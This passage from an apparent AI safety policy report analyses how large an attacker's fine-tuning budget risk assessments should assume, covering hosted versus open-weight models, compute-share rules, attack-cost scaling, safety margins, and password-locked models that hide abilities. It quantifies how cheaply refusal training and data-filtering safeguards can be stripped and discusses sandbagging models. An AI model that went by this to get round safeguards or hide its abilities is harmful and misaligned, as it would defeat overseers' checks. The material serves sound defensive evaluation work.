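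Anthropic assessed how dangerous a model was separately from the risk of offering it through a hosted service. To decide whether a model had reached the capability threshold, it disregarded safety training and considered what someone could get from the model after stealing and fine-tuning it. A model could therefore reach the threshold and still be safe to offer through a well-defended service. This approach requires two attacker budgets for the same model, one for customers and one for thieves.

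### Does hosting justify a smaller budget?

The argument for assuming a smaller budget is that a provider can refuse a customer, monitor what a tuned model does and switch it off. If the assessors have underestimated S(B), the provider can withdraw the service before many people exploit the error. Tse and colleagues accept higher capability thresholds for closed models partly for these reasons.

Withdrawing a fine-tuning service can be slow. OpenAI is taking eight months to close its service to existing customers. It announced no emergency and could presumably act faster in one, but a provider with thousands of businesses relying on tuned models would hesitate to shut them all down on a suspicion.

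Someone who steals the weights escapes every restriction in the table, which is the strongest reason to ignore hosted limits. An assessment should budget for theft separately, and assign the budget for full access to the weights only to groups that could plausibly get past the developer's security. Treating every customer as a successful thief would make a hosted model look as dangerous as an open one, and would give the developer no reason to invest in security or screening.

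Pooled accounts are a weaker objection than the possibility that a provider may later loosen its limits, because an assessor can include pooled accounts in the calculation, as the worked example does. Between 15 September and 20 November 2026, Google added reinforcement fine-tuning to its console and opened supervised fine-tuning of a newer model for general use. An August assessment that relied on the old list of models and methods would have been out of date within weeks, even if Google had not changed the models themselves.

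Wei warns that offering a fine-tuning service for a closed model greatly enlarges its attack surface compared with offering no fine-tuning. The right budget for a hosted model usually lies between zero and the full-weight budget, depending on the attacker's aim. For anti-refusal training, the assessor should assume that the service's limits hardly lower the budget. For a new skill that needs a large amount of recognisably harmful data, a much smaller budget is defensible if the provider has tested the service's limits.

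### Partly protected weights

Some releases could fall between a hosted service and fully open weights. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose developer publishes most of the weights for anyone to retrain but protects a small, safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The defence adds a component after the model's last layer to block the training signal from harmful examples, so those examples barely change the rest of the model. In six combinations of model and dataset, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. The defence impaired legitimate training more noticeably on one of the harder datasets.

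The attacker in these tests has one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 100 harmful examples, which is less than a skilled developer could obtain. Huang and colleagues also exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, because they expect this to take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the attacker has the model on their own machine and can work on that part for as long as they like. One person who succeeded could publish the result for everyone else.

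Huang and colleagues point out that a hosted service makes the protected part easier to defend, because the provider keeps more control. A partly protected release lacks that advantage, so its budget depends on how much effort it takes to remove the protection, which their experiments don't measure. Until someone measures that effort, an assessor should use the full-weight budget.

### When to assess again

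Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release. Opening a closed model to fine-tuning is a change in the form of release, even though users don't get the weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required new tests every three months, to account for improvements in fine-tuning methods and tools.

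For a hosted service, any loosening of the terms of access should also trigger a new assessment, as should a new training method. Looser terms include a higher cap, a weaker screen, less strict identity checks and permission to export weights. If the provider in the worked example raised its cap from 50 million to 300 million tokens per account, the attacker could use about as much data as O'Brien and colleagues did, even though the model had not changed.

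Other triggers are outside the provider's control, such as theft of weights, a published way around the screen, or the discovery that accounts the provider had counted as separate customers are linked. Anthropic's policy went further. If new evidence showed that testers had underestimated a deployed model and that it could cross a threshold, the company would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

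## Should the budget be stated as a share of the model's training compute?

Compute share is the compute used for fine-tuning divided by the compute used to pretrain the model. It is attractive because a single figure, such as 1 percent, could apply to models of every size. It is useful for comparing experiments and for checking whether an assumed budget makes sense. But it describes attackers badly, because an attacker's budget doesn't depend on how much the developer spent.

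### Turning an attack into a percentage

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Training one takes roughly

C = 6 × P × D

arithmetic operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. About a third of the work is running the text through the model, and the rest is calculating how to adjust the weights. An attacker who fine-tunes the same model has the same P, so it cancels:

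compute share = (6 × P × D<sub>fine-tuning</sub>) / (6 × P × D<sub>pretraining</sub>) = D<sub>fine-tuning</sub> / D<sub>pretraining</sub>.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them by fine-tuning on up to 305 million. By this formula, their longest attack used 0.055 percent of the training compute.

The attack's share of training compute is four times as large when measured in chip time as when measured in tokens. The researchers estimate that a full training run took about 15,632 GPU-hours on H100s. The attack took 34 GPU-hours on H200s, or 0.22 percent of that figure. Fine-tuning evidently used the chips much less efficiently, likely in part because each step processed only 16 passages, compared with about 2,000 in pretraining. An assessor who reports a share therefore has to say whether it refers to tokens, operations or GPU-hours.

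At $3 per GPU-hour, the attack cost about $100 and the training run about $47,000. The earlier estimate of $200 for the attack is compatible with this, because the same 34 GPU-hours would cost that much at about $6 each.

"Training cost" is also ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues did all the project's pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. One percent of the training cost could mean $470 if we count a single model, or $4,760 if we count every run that contributed to the research. The choice could matter even more for a large developer, which also pays for failed runs, experiments and staff.

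### Anthropic's 1 percent rule

Anthropic stated the budget as a share of training cost in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for a class of dangerous models called ASL-3. A model was in this class if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. A model was also in the class if post-training costing "less than 1% of the total training cost" could make it meet either condition.

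Anthropic's 1 percent budget covered fine-tuning, prompting, tools and the software around a model, using the best techniques the company knew of at the time. Anthropic disregarded trained refusals partly because it judged that an attacker could almost certainly remove them within that budget. The experiments described earlier support this judgement.

The rule seems to have measured how close a model was to a dangerous ability more than what an attacker could afford. It applied in the same way to autonomous replication, which need not involve an attacker, and the definition did not tie the 1 percent to any particular group.

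Anthropic dropped the figure on 15 October 2024, explaining in the new policy's changelog that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. The new policy required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and, at a minimum, to do basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic described attackers who start without specialised expertise but have up to a year and an unspecified amount of funding.

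The worry about outdated methods was reasonable. In the same document, Anthropic informally estimated that each year's improvements in post-training were equivalent to tripling the training compute. If so, a 1 percent budget would have added considerably more capability in 2024 than in 2023.

But the new requirement is harder for outsiders to check. Under the old one, they could in principle have asked Anthropic whether it had spent 1 percent. To judge whether it has matched "realistic attackers", they need to know which attackers it had in mind and what resources it thought those attackers had.

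The percentage hadn't guaranteed thorough testing either. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Neither requires training. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Its published summaries of later versions of the policy, up to version 3.4 in July 2026, do not mention a return to a percentage.

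### What a percentage buys

A share of training compute has some advantages over a sum of money. Each training step takes more computation on a larger model, and a budget stated as a share grows with the model to allow for this. A share also sets the number of operations regardless of GPU rental prices, which affect how much training a fixed sum buys.

A problem arises when the assessor has to say who the attacker is. In an online discussion of defences against fine-tuning, one participant suggested that defenders should assume a budget of at least $1 million for people in the open-source community who want to unlock models. For China or a large terrorist group, the participant suggested 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch.

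These suggestions are consistent only for models that cost at least $100 million to train. Below that, 1 percent of the training cost is less than $1 million, so the low estimate for a state is smaller than the budget for hobbyists. For a model like O'Brien and colleagues', China's budget would be between $470 and $4,700.

For the three attacker tiers that train models, the table expresses the illustrative compute budgets as shares of each model's training compute. The first model comes from O'Brien and colleagues. The other two are hypothetical, although $300 million is in the range reported for leading systems.

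| Training cost of the model | 1 percent of it | Skilled developer ($17,000) | Professional team ($415,000) | Well-resourced actor ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $47,000 | $470 | 36% | Almost 9 times the training cost | 64 times the training cost |
| $10 million | $100,000 | 0.17% | 4.2% | 30% |
| $300 million | $3 million | 0.006% | 0.14% | 1% |

An assessor who applied 1 percent to all three models would be assuming a different attacker for each. For the most expensive model, 1 percent happens to match the budget of a well-resourced actor. For the $10 million model, it is less than a professional team could spend, and for the cheapest it is a trivial sum.

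If the standard is 1 percent of training compute, the developer of a small model could meet it by testing against an attacker with a few hundred dollars. This may matter little if small models are harmless, but a small model can be dangerous in a narrow field, as the concern about Evo 2 and other biological models suggests.

A share also leaves out the other parts of a budget, especially data, and an attacker might run out of useful text long before running out of compute. One percent of the pretraining tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would be 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as in their longest attack. That attack went twice through a collection of about 24,000 scientific papers. To reach 1 percent with the same collection, the attacker would need about 36 passes and would probably gain less from each one.

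### The cost of starting from scratch

An attacker has no reason to use more compute on fine-tuning a model than it would take to train an equally useful one from scratch. The break-even budget is therefore at most roughly 100 percent of the model's training compute. A safeguard that takes more compute than this to undo gives no extra protection against an attacker who can pretrain a model.

The ceiling limits how much any safeguard can help a small model. Even a perfect safeguard on O'Brien and colleagues' model could add at most about $47,000 to such an attacker's compute costs, an amount a professional team could afford. The same safeguard on a $300 million model could be worth a great deal.

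In practice the ceiling may be far below 100 percent, because pretraining teaches language and many subjects, while the attacker needs to add only the knowledge the model lacks. Two studies of small models suggest how much less compute this can take. Both removed medical text from the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers.

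Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

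But fine-tuning can close such a gap quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and measured how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, or 0.0005 percent of its pretraining data.

That is about a hundredth of the share that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because predicting the next word of a medical paper is a different test from answering questions about its contents. Glarou and Jaggi also fine-tuned a model with a stronger safeguard well past the point where its next-word predictions had recovered, and it still did worse on medical questions than a model protected by filtering alone. Whether a given share of compute is enough for an attack to succeed can therefore depend on the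 test.

The ceiling also helps check the budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not train an equally good model from scratch. Whether a seven-figure budget is consistent with that assumption depends on how much compute gpt-oss took to train. If it took 2 million GPU-hours, a figure chosen for illustration, then at $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million would buy a quarter of the training compute and $10 million would buy two and a half times as much as the training run used. At $3 per GPU-hour, the range would be 17 to 167 percent.

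In the upper part of either range, the attacker would have enough compute to repeat the training, and only a lack of expertise, data or software would prevent it. If gpt-oss took 20 million GPU-hours instead, the same money would buy at most a quarter of the run, and the assumptions would be consistent. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a dollar figure alone, which is a good reason to report a share as well.

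The ceiling does not apply to every attacker. One who can follow a fine-tuning recipe but cannot pretrain a model might rationally pay more than the original training cost if they have no other option. For attackers who can pretrain, the ceiling is the cost of training an equivalent model today, which falls as methods and chips improve. It can fall further if they can start from another open-weight model.

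### Does the cost of an attack grow with the model?

Assessors of large models have to extrapolate from experiments on small ones. A simple way to do so is to assume that the cost follows a power law:

C = C<sub>0</sub> × (N / N<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup>.

C<sub>0</sub> is the measured compute needed to undo a safeguard in a model with N<sub>0</sub> weights, and C is the predicted compute for a model with N weights. The exponent k describes how quickly compute grows with model size. If k is 1, the larger model needs the same number of fine-tuning tokens, and the attack takes more compute only because each token does. The larger model needs more tokens if k is above 1 and fewer if k is below 1.

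Developers who follow a common rule for efficient training increase the number of pretraining tokens in proportion to the number of weights, so pretraining compute grows with the square of model size. A safeguard's compute share therefore stays constant as models grow only if k is 2, and it falls if k is lower.

Suppose the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model had been just long enough to succeed, so that C<sub>0</sub> is about $100 at 6.9 billion weights. The predicted cost for a model with a trillion weights, 145 times as many, would then be:

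| k | Predicted compute cost at a trillion weights | Lowest tier that could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About $1,200 | Skilled developer |
| 0.9 | About $9,000 | Skilled developer |
| 1 | About $15,000 | Skilled developer |
| 1.8 | About $790,000 | Well-resourced actor |
| 2 | About $2.1 million | Well-resourced actor |

Increasing the exponent k from 1 to 2 raises the predicted cost 145-fold, a larger change than any plausible error in the price of a GPU would cause. The k a safeguard needs to raise the cost from $100 to $10,000 also depends on model size. It is about 2 for a model with 70 billion weights and about 1 for a model with 700 billion.

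There are reasons to expect a low k. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may need fewer to recover a skill. They may also reconstruct missing knowledge from related material the developer left in.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated their experiments at several model sizes, so their results can be used to estimate k for four safeguards. These are document filtering, token filtering, an unlearning method applied after training on filtered data, and their own method, suppression. Suppression also starts from filtered data, but once every 50 pretraining steps it adds a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In every case, the attacker used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest.

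| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it at 113 million weights | Tokens at 1.03 billion weights | Estimated k | Change in compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.006% to 0.0005% |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 | 0.008% to 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 | 0.007% to 0.001% |
| Filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2.09 million | 1.8 | 0.017% to 0.010% |

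These values of k come from comparing the smallest and largest models, assuming compute is proportional to weights times tokens. For suppression, the largest model had 9.1 times as many weights as the smallest, and the attack used 5.4 times as many tokens. The attack therefore took about 49 times as much compute, which gives k = log 49 / log 9.1, or about 1.8.

The share of training compute needed to undo each of the four safeguards was lower in the larger model, even though suppression took far more tokens to undo in that model. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute. The share fell faster for unlearning than for filtering. If this pattern continues, a fixed budget of 1 percent will exceed the compute needed to undo these safeguards by a growing factor as models get larger.

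Suppression is the most encouraging result for defenders, but it is too early to rely on a k of 1.8. k ranges from about 1.3 to 2.4 between neighbouring model sizes, so the points don't lie on a clean power law. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker setting for suppression and a stricter one for token filtering in their largest model. They warn that their results may not carry over to larger models or to actually hazardous knowledge.

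The absolute costs are also tiny. Fine-tuning a model of 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, one GPU could finish in about two minutes, for roughly 10 cents. The attack was 20 times longer with suppression than with filtering alone, but the difference would hardly matter to an attacker.

The starting cost, C<sub>0</sub>, is also in doubt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the most durable result available, from O'Brien and colleagues. Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to fine-tuning, because different parameters can produce the same function. The paper attributes the filtered models' resistance to this effect, and reports that cheaply changing an unfiltered model's parameters reproduces the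 resistance. If that is right, an attacker might remove the resistance just as cheaply, and the cost of restoring the filtered knowledge could be well below $100. Every prediction in the trillion-weight table would fall in proportion.

Even a well-measured k might not answer an assessor's question. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker has to match an unfiltered model of the same size, a target that gets harder to reach as models grow, whereas a capability threshold is fixed. A larger model may start closer to that threshold and need less fine-tuning to cross it, so the break-even budget could fall with size even as the compute needed to fully undo a safeguard rises. A model that already meets the threshold has a break-even budget of zero, however much compute its pretraining used.

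To estimate the exponent that matters for release decisions, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and measure how much fine-tuning compute each one needs to reach the same dangerous-capability score. A developer that trains several sizes of each model could do this with the smaller ones before releasing the largest.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and sparse models

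The formula for compute share works well when an attacker trains on a fixed set of documents. It needs adjusting for several other common kinds of training, and it barely works for one of them.

The formula leaves out the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, and training on it takes another 6 × P. If the attacker generates four attempts of equal length and trains on only one, the total is 14 × P for each token used in training, more than twice what the formula gives. The attacker may also need to run a second model to grade the attempts.

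GPU-hours can rise further because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they process it in training. Chips may also sit idle while the model waits for a web page to load or a program to run. OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss combined reinforcement learning with web browsing, so a share based only on training tokens would have understated the resources it used. An assessor can correct for this by counting all the compute in the attack, including discarded attempts.

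Developers also use reinforcement learning before release, which adds to the training compute that the attacker's budget is measured against. Total training cost, the base used in Anthropic's rule, includes this reinforcement learning, but pretraining compute does not. The more a developer spends on post-training, the more the two measures differ.

Distillation is harder to account for. An attacker who trains a model on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the stronger model's training without supplying the compute for it. OpenAI's testers did something similar when they trained gpt-oss on material from o3 and its predecessor. Counting the compute used to generate the outputs would not solve this, because most of their value comes from the stronger model's own training. But adding all the compute used for that training would be absurd, since the attacker never supplies it.

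The model under review may itself have been distilled, that is, trained on a larger model's answers. A distilled model can be more capable than its training compute suggests, so one percent of that compute would be a very low budget for a model that capable. The ceiling on the budget also falls, because an attacker could distill the same stronger model instead of pretraining from scratch. A compute share is therefore least informative where distillation takes little compute.

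Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. The formula still works if P is the number of active weights in both the numerator and the denominator, but mixing active and total counts can cause a large error. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, using the total for fine-tuning and the active number for pretraining would overstate the share by a factor of 20.

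Even the correct share is a poor guide to the hardware the attacker needs, because the attacker still has to keep all trillion weights in memory. The scaling formula is ambiguous in the same way, because its N could mean total or active weights, and a value of k estimated from dense models does not show which to use.

LoRA makes a smaller difference in the other direction. It reduces the work from about 6 × P operations per token to about 4 × P, because the attacker doesn't have to calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. Two attacks that train on the same number of tokens can therefore differ by a third in compute.

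An assessor should set the budget in terms of the attacker's resources, including GPU-hours, data, expertise and time, and report the share of training compute as a secondary figure. For O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, the entry could read, "34 H200-hours, about $100; 305 million tokens from two passes through about 24,000 papers; 0.055 percent of pretraining tokens, or 0.22 percent of training GPU-hours." A reader could then work out who could afford the attack and how much less it cost than training from scratch. "Less than 1 percent" would also be true of this attack, but it would be equally true of a $3 million attack on a frontier model.

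## How large a safety margin should cover what determined attackers could do beyond the tests?

A safety margin is the allowance an assessment makes for attackers doing better than its testers did. Assessors can state it in money, training compute or points on a test. For example, if the capability threshold is a score of 60, a developer might require stronger safeguards from 50 upwards. European Union rules call for developers of the most capable models to include a margin, but there is no settled way to calculate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the right amount of elicitation as an open question, because there is always another way to improve a model's score.

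Attackers may have more time, better data or more skill than testers. There may also be many attackers, and only one has to succeed. After a model is released, researchers keep publishing better methods and compute gets cheaper. A developer can make up for a lack of time or skill by spending more on its tests, but it can't test methods that haven't been invented yet.

### Less time, data or skill

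METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, designed an example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can work on them for years, so the protocol has the developer raise the model's score to allow for later improvements before comparing it with the thresholds. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this allowance has to cover other people's fine-tuning.

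METR (2024) estimated how large the safety margin should be by measuring how much agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, improved with extra work. The agents attempted 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, to about 30 percent. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

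The result suggests that a modest margin may be enough if the developer has already trained the model well as an agent, and that a team testing a poorly trained version needs a much larger one. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left out some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks also didn't focus on dangerous skills, which OpenAI may have done less to develop, and that would leave more room for improvement. Testers can also lower a model's score by accident through their choice of agent program. Two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

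METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines build part of the safety margin into the scoring. Testers first improve the model on practice tasks, then sort its failures on the real test by how easily they could be fixed. If a failure, such as a refusal or a software bug, has an easy fix that would work everywhere, they repair it or count the task as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept, and the testers have already tried to fix that weakness on the practice tasks, it still counts as a failure. A model that solved 40 tasks out of 100, refused 15 and failed 5 because of bugs could therefore score 60 instead of 40.

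METR also wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score. METR describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them. The second team may be the most useful part because it measures how much the first team missed, which otherwise has to be guessed. If second teams usually gained 5 points and once gained 15, the next assessor would have some basis for choosing a margin.

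### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

Researchers can also measure what testers miss by hiding a skill in a model and seeing whether testers can find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use their full ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. They could measure how far the fine-tuning fell short by comparing each model's performance afterward with its performance when given the password.

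On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of their own ability, and adding more of these demonstrations could not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3 in 2024, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to draw out weapons-related and hacking skills. An attacker with better demonstrations might have got more out of the model, and Anthropic could not have ruled this out by spending more on compute.

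The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak one that got few problems right, which left few correct answers to reward. This matters most for skills beyond the testers' own, because they can't write good demonstrations of them. If they can't recognise a good answer either, reinforcement learning will not help.

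These models were fairly easy to unlock. They already had the skill, and nobody had tried to make it hard to recover. In a separate experiment with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the models had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success with an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak. The paper adds training stages that make a hidden skill harder to recover, one aimed at prompting and another at fine-tuning.

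Methods for finding hidden skills are also changing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that works on the model's internal parts instead of training it on examples. The researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers some of the hidden skill, then compare its internal activity with and without this help to find the parts that may be holding the skill back. They apply the method to a password-locked model and to a version with circuit breaking added, which should be harder to unlock.

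METR suggests, but does not require, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model as a check. This could also set a minimum for the margin. If a locked copy scores 60 with the password and the testers reach only 54 without it, they have missed 6 points of a skill the model certainly has, and a margin below 6 points would be hard to defend. The check does not measure skills the model would have to learn.

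### Many people trying at once

METR acknowledges that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. It asks testers only to confirm that they know of no method that would predictably produce such a gain. That is a reasonable limit on what one team can promise, but it leaves a risk for open-weight models, since thousands of people will experiment on a popular one.

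If each new strategy had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a large gain, a team that tried 5 would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one, and a crowd that tried 500 would have an over 99 percent chance. Real strategies overlap, so the chances would rise more slowly.

There is little direct evidence on how much a crowd of attackers adds, but the attacks on safeguards described earlier suggest that it helps. Qi and colleagues overturned a claim of durability largely by repeating the same attacks with different random seeds. If chance can make that much difference, so can a few hundred people with different ideas. Several small test teams working separately may therefore represent outside attackers better than one large team with the same total budget.

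Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model are harmless, but a malicious group can copy whatever methods honest researchers publish. The safety margin for an open-weight release therefore has to cover the best public method, no matter who develops it.

### Better methods after release

The best historical survey of such methods is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked at techniques that improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare them, they worked out how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, then

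compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, although some techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
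| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on the model's own solutions to coding puzzles, checked by a computer | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Using these numbers directly as margins would be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests on which their methods did well. A number can also be high because extra training compute barely helps on that particular test. Most of the techniques improve only some skills, and the combined gain from several is probably smaller than the product of their separate gains. Developers now use many of these techniques before release, so the list doesn't show how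 much more a 2026 model could be improved.

The survey does show that a good method is often followed by a better one. Researchers had already taught models to check mathematical solutions by whether the final answer was right. Marking each step of the reasoning instead improved performance by about as much as another eightfold increase in training compute. Larger models also tended to benefit more than small ones, so assessors can't assume that the room for improvement shrinks as models get better.

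Davidson and colleagues suggest a buffer to allow for later improvements. A developer could treat a model as having a dangerous capability at a lower success rate, or after it passes fewer tasks, than would actually be concerning. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they give as an example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

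### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The same policy contained the best-known attempt to put a number on a margin. Anthropic planned to test its models whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure counts better training methods as extra compute. Anthropic also designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two.

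The buffer's main purpose was to avoid training a model past the threshold between tests. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could grow fourfold before the next test and still have a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 to spare. Anthropic also expected that if it found it had underestimated a model already in use, the buffer would in most cases mean it did not have to withdraw the model.

Anthropic later estimated that a year of post-training progress was worth a tripling of training compute. As a rough guide, at that rate a factor of 1.5 would have covered about four and a half months of progress, longer than the three months between scheduled tests. The whole sixfold buffer would last about 20 months for a model that Anthropic did not train further, and three years of progress would require a factor of 27. A single technique could also use up the buffer in one field, as most of those in Davidson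 and colleagues' survey gave gains worth close to or more than six times the training compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It believed the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

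Anthropic also extended the time between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. This probably made each test better, but it also gave outsiders more time to improve their methods. At a rate of tripling every year, six months of progress amounts to a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the factor of 1.5 that the old buffer would have left in the worst case.

By 2025, Anthropic described its safety margin in words instead of setting a number. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It also informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. It left some margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing, but warned that these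 effects were very difficult to estimate.

A strength of the 2025 policy was that if Anthropic could not make its case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection. Its weakness was the word "surprising", which gives outsiders no way to check the margin. Published techniques have had gains above 20 on particular tests, so another gain of that size perhaps shouldn't surprise anyone, but a developer could still call it surprising after the fact.

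### Falling costs

The price of compute is easier to project. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the performance of AI hardware per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of model performance about threefold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level about 4.2-fold a year. Over three years, the cost falls 2.7-fold with hardware gains alone (1.4<sup>3</sup>) and 74-fold with both (4.2<sup>3</sup>).

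Suppose testers spend $50,000 on fine-tuning, and want the result to cover an attacker who has $1 million. The attacker already has 20 times as much money. If r is the yearly fall in costs and t the number of years after the test, then

shortfall = (attacker's budget / testers' spending) × r<sup>t</sup>.

After three years, the shortfall is 20 × 2.7, or about 55, at the slower rate. At the faster rate it is about 1,480.

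| Time after the test | Shortfall if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Shortfall if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 24 | 41 |
| One year | 28 | 84 |
| Three years | 55 | 1,480 |
| Five years | 108 | About 26,000 |

The faster rate is probably too high for fine-tuning. The threefold estimate measures the resources needed to train a model to a given performance, and some of that progress comes from better architectures and pretraining data. An attacker who fine-tunes an old model is stuck with the architecture and pretraining its developer chose, and benefits only from better fine-tuning methods and new data and tools. Progress in algorithms also tends to come in jumps, so even an accurate average rate could be badly wrong for a particular three-year period.

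Anthropic's estimate of a tripling each year uses the same number, but it describes how much new post-training methods improve a model, measured in pretraining compute. It doesn't mean that a fixed amount of fine-tuning costs a third as much each year. An assessor who multiplied both figures into the same margin might count the same progress twice.

The table's last row shows that the faster rate can give unrealistic results. A shortfall of 26,000 means the testers would have to spend $1.3 billion today to match what the attacker could do with $1 million in five years. That is far above the ceiling set by the cost of training a model from scratch.

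The 4.2 figure applies better to training from scratch than to fine-tuning. If it holds, a model that cost $10 million to train could be matched from scratch for about $135,000 three years later, which a professional team could afford. For fine-tuning the existing weights, 1.4 is a reasonable minimum, and the true rate is probably between 1.4 and 4.2. Researchers could narrow this range by fine-tuning one older model with each year's best public methods and recording the cost of reaching a fixed score.

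The margin should also depend on how quickly the score rises with spending, since a 55-fold shortfall doesn't mean that the attacker's model will be 55 times as dangerous. Testers could measure this by fine-tuning at $500, $5,000 and $50,000. If each tenfold increase added 4 points, a 55-fold shortfall would call for a margin of about 7 points, and a 1,480-fold shortfall for about 13. The large disagreement about costs would then change the margin by about 6 points. This works only if the trend continues, and a new method or a much better dataset could break it.

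### Add a margin or run a stronger test?

A developer could try to outdo the attackers in its own tests instead of testing modestly and adding a margin. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a test team that stands in for the people who might misuse a model. If the team is at least as capable as those people, its best result is an upper bound on what they could achieve. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model, and each would probably be more skilled.

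Anthropic has set itself a similar goal for prompt-based attacks. It wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The standard is demanding, but the company can check it by comparing what the two groups find. A developer could run a similar check for fine-tuning by giving outside teams secure access to the weights before release and seeing whether they beat its own result.

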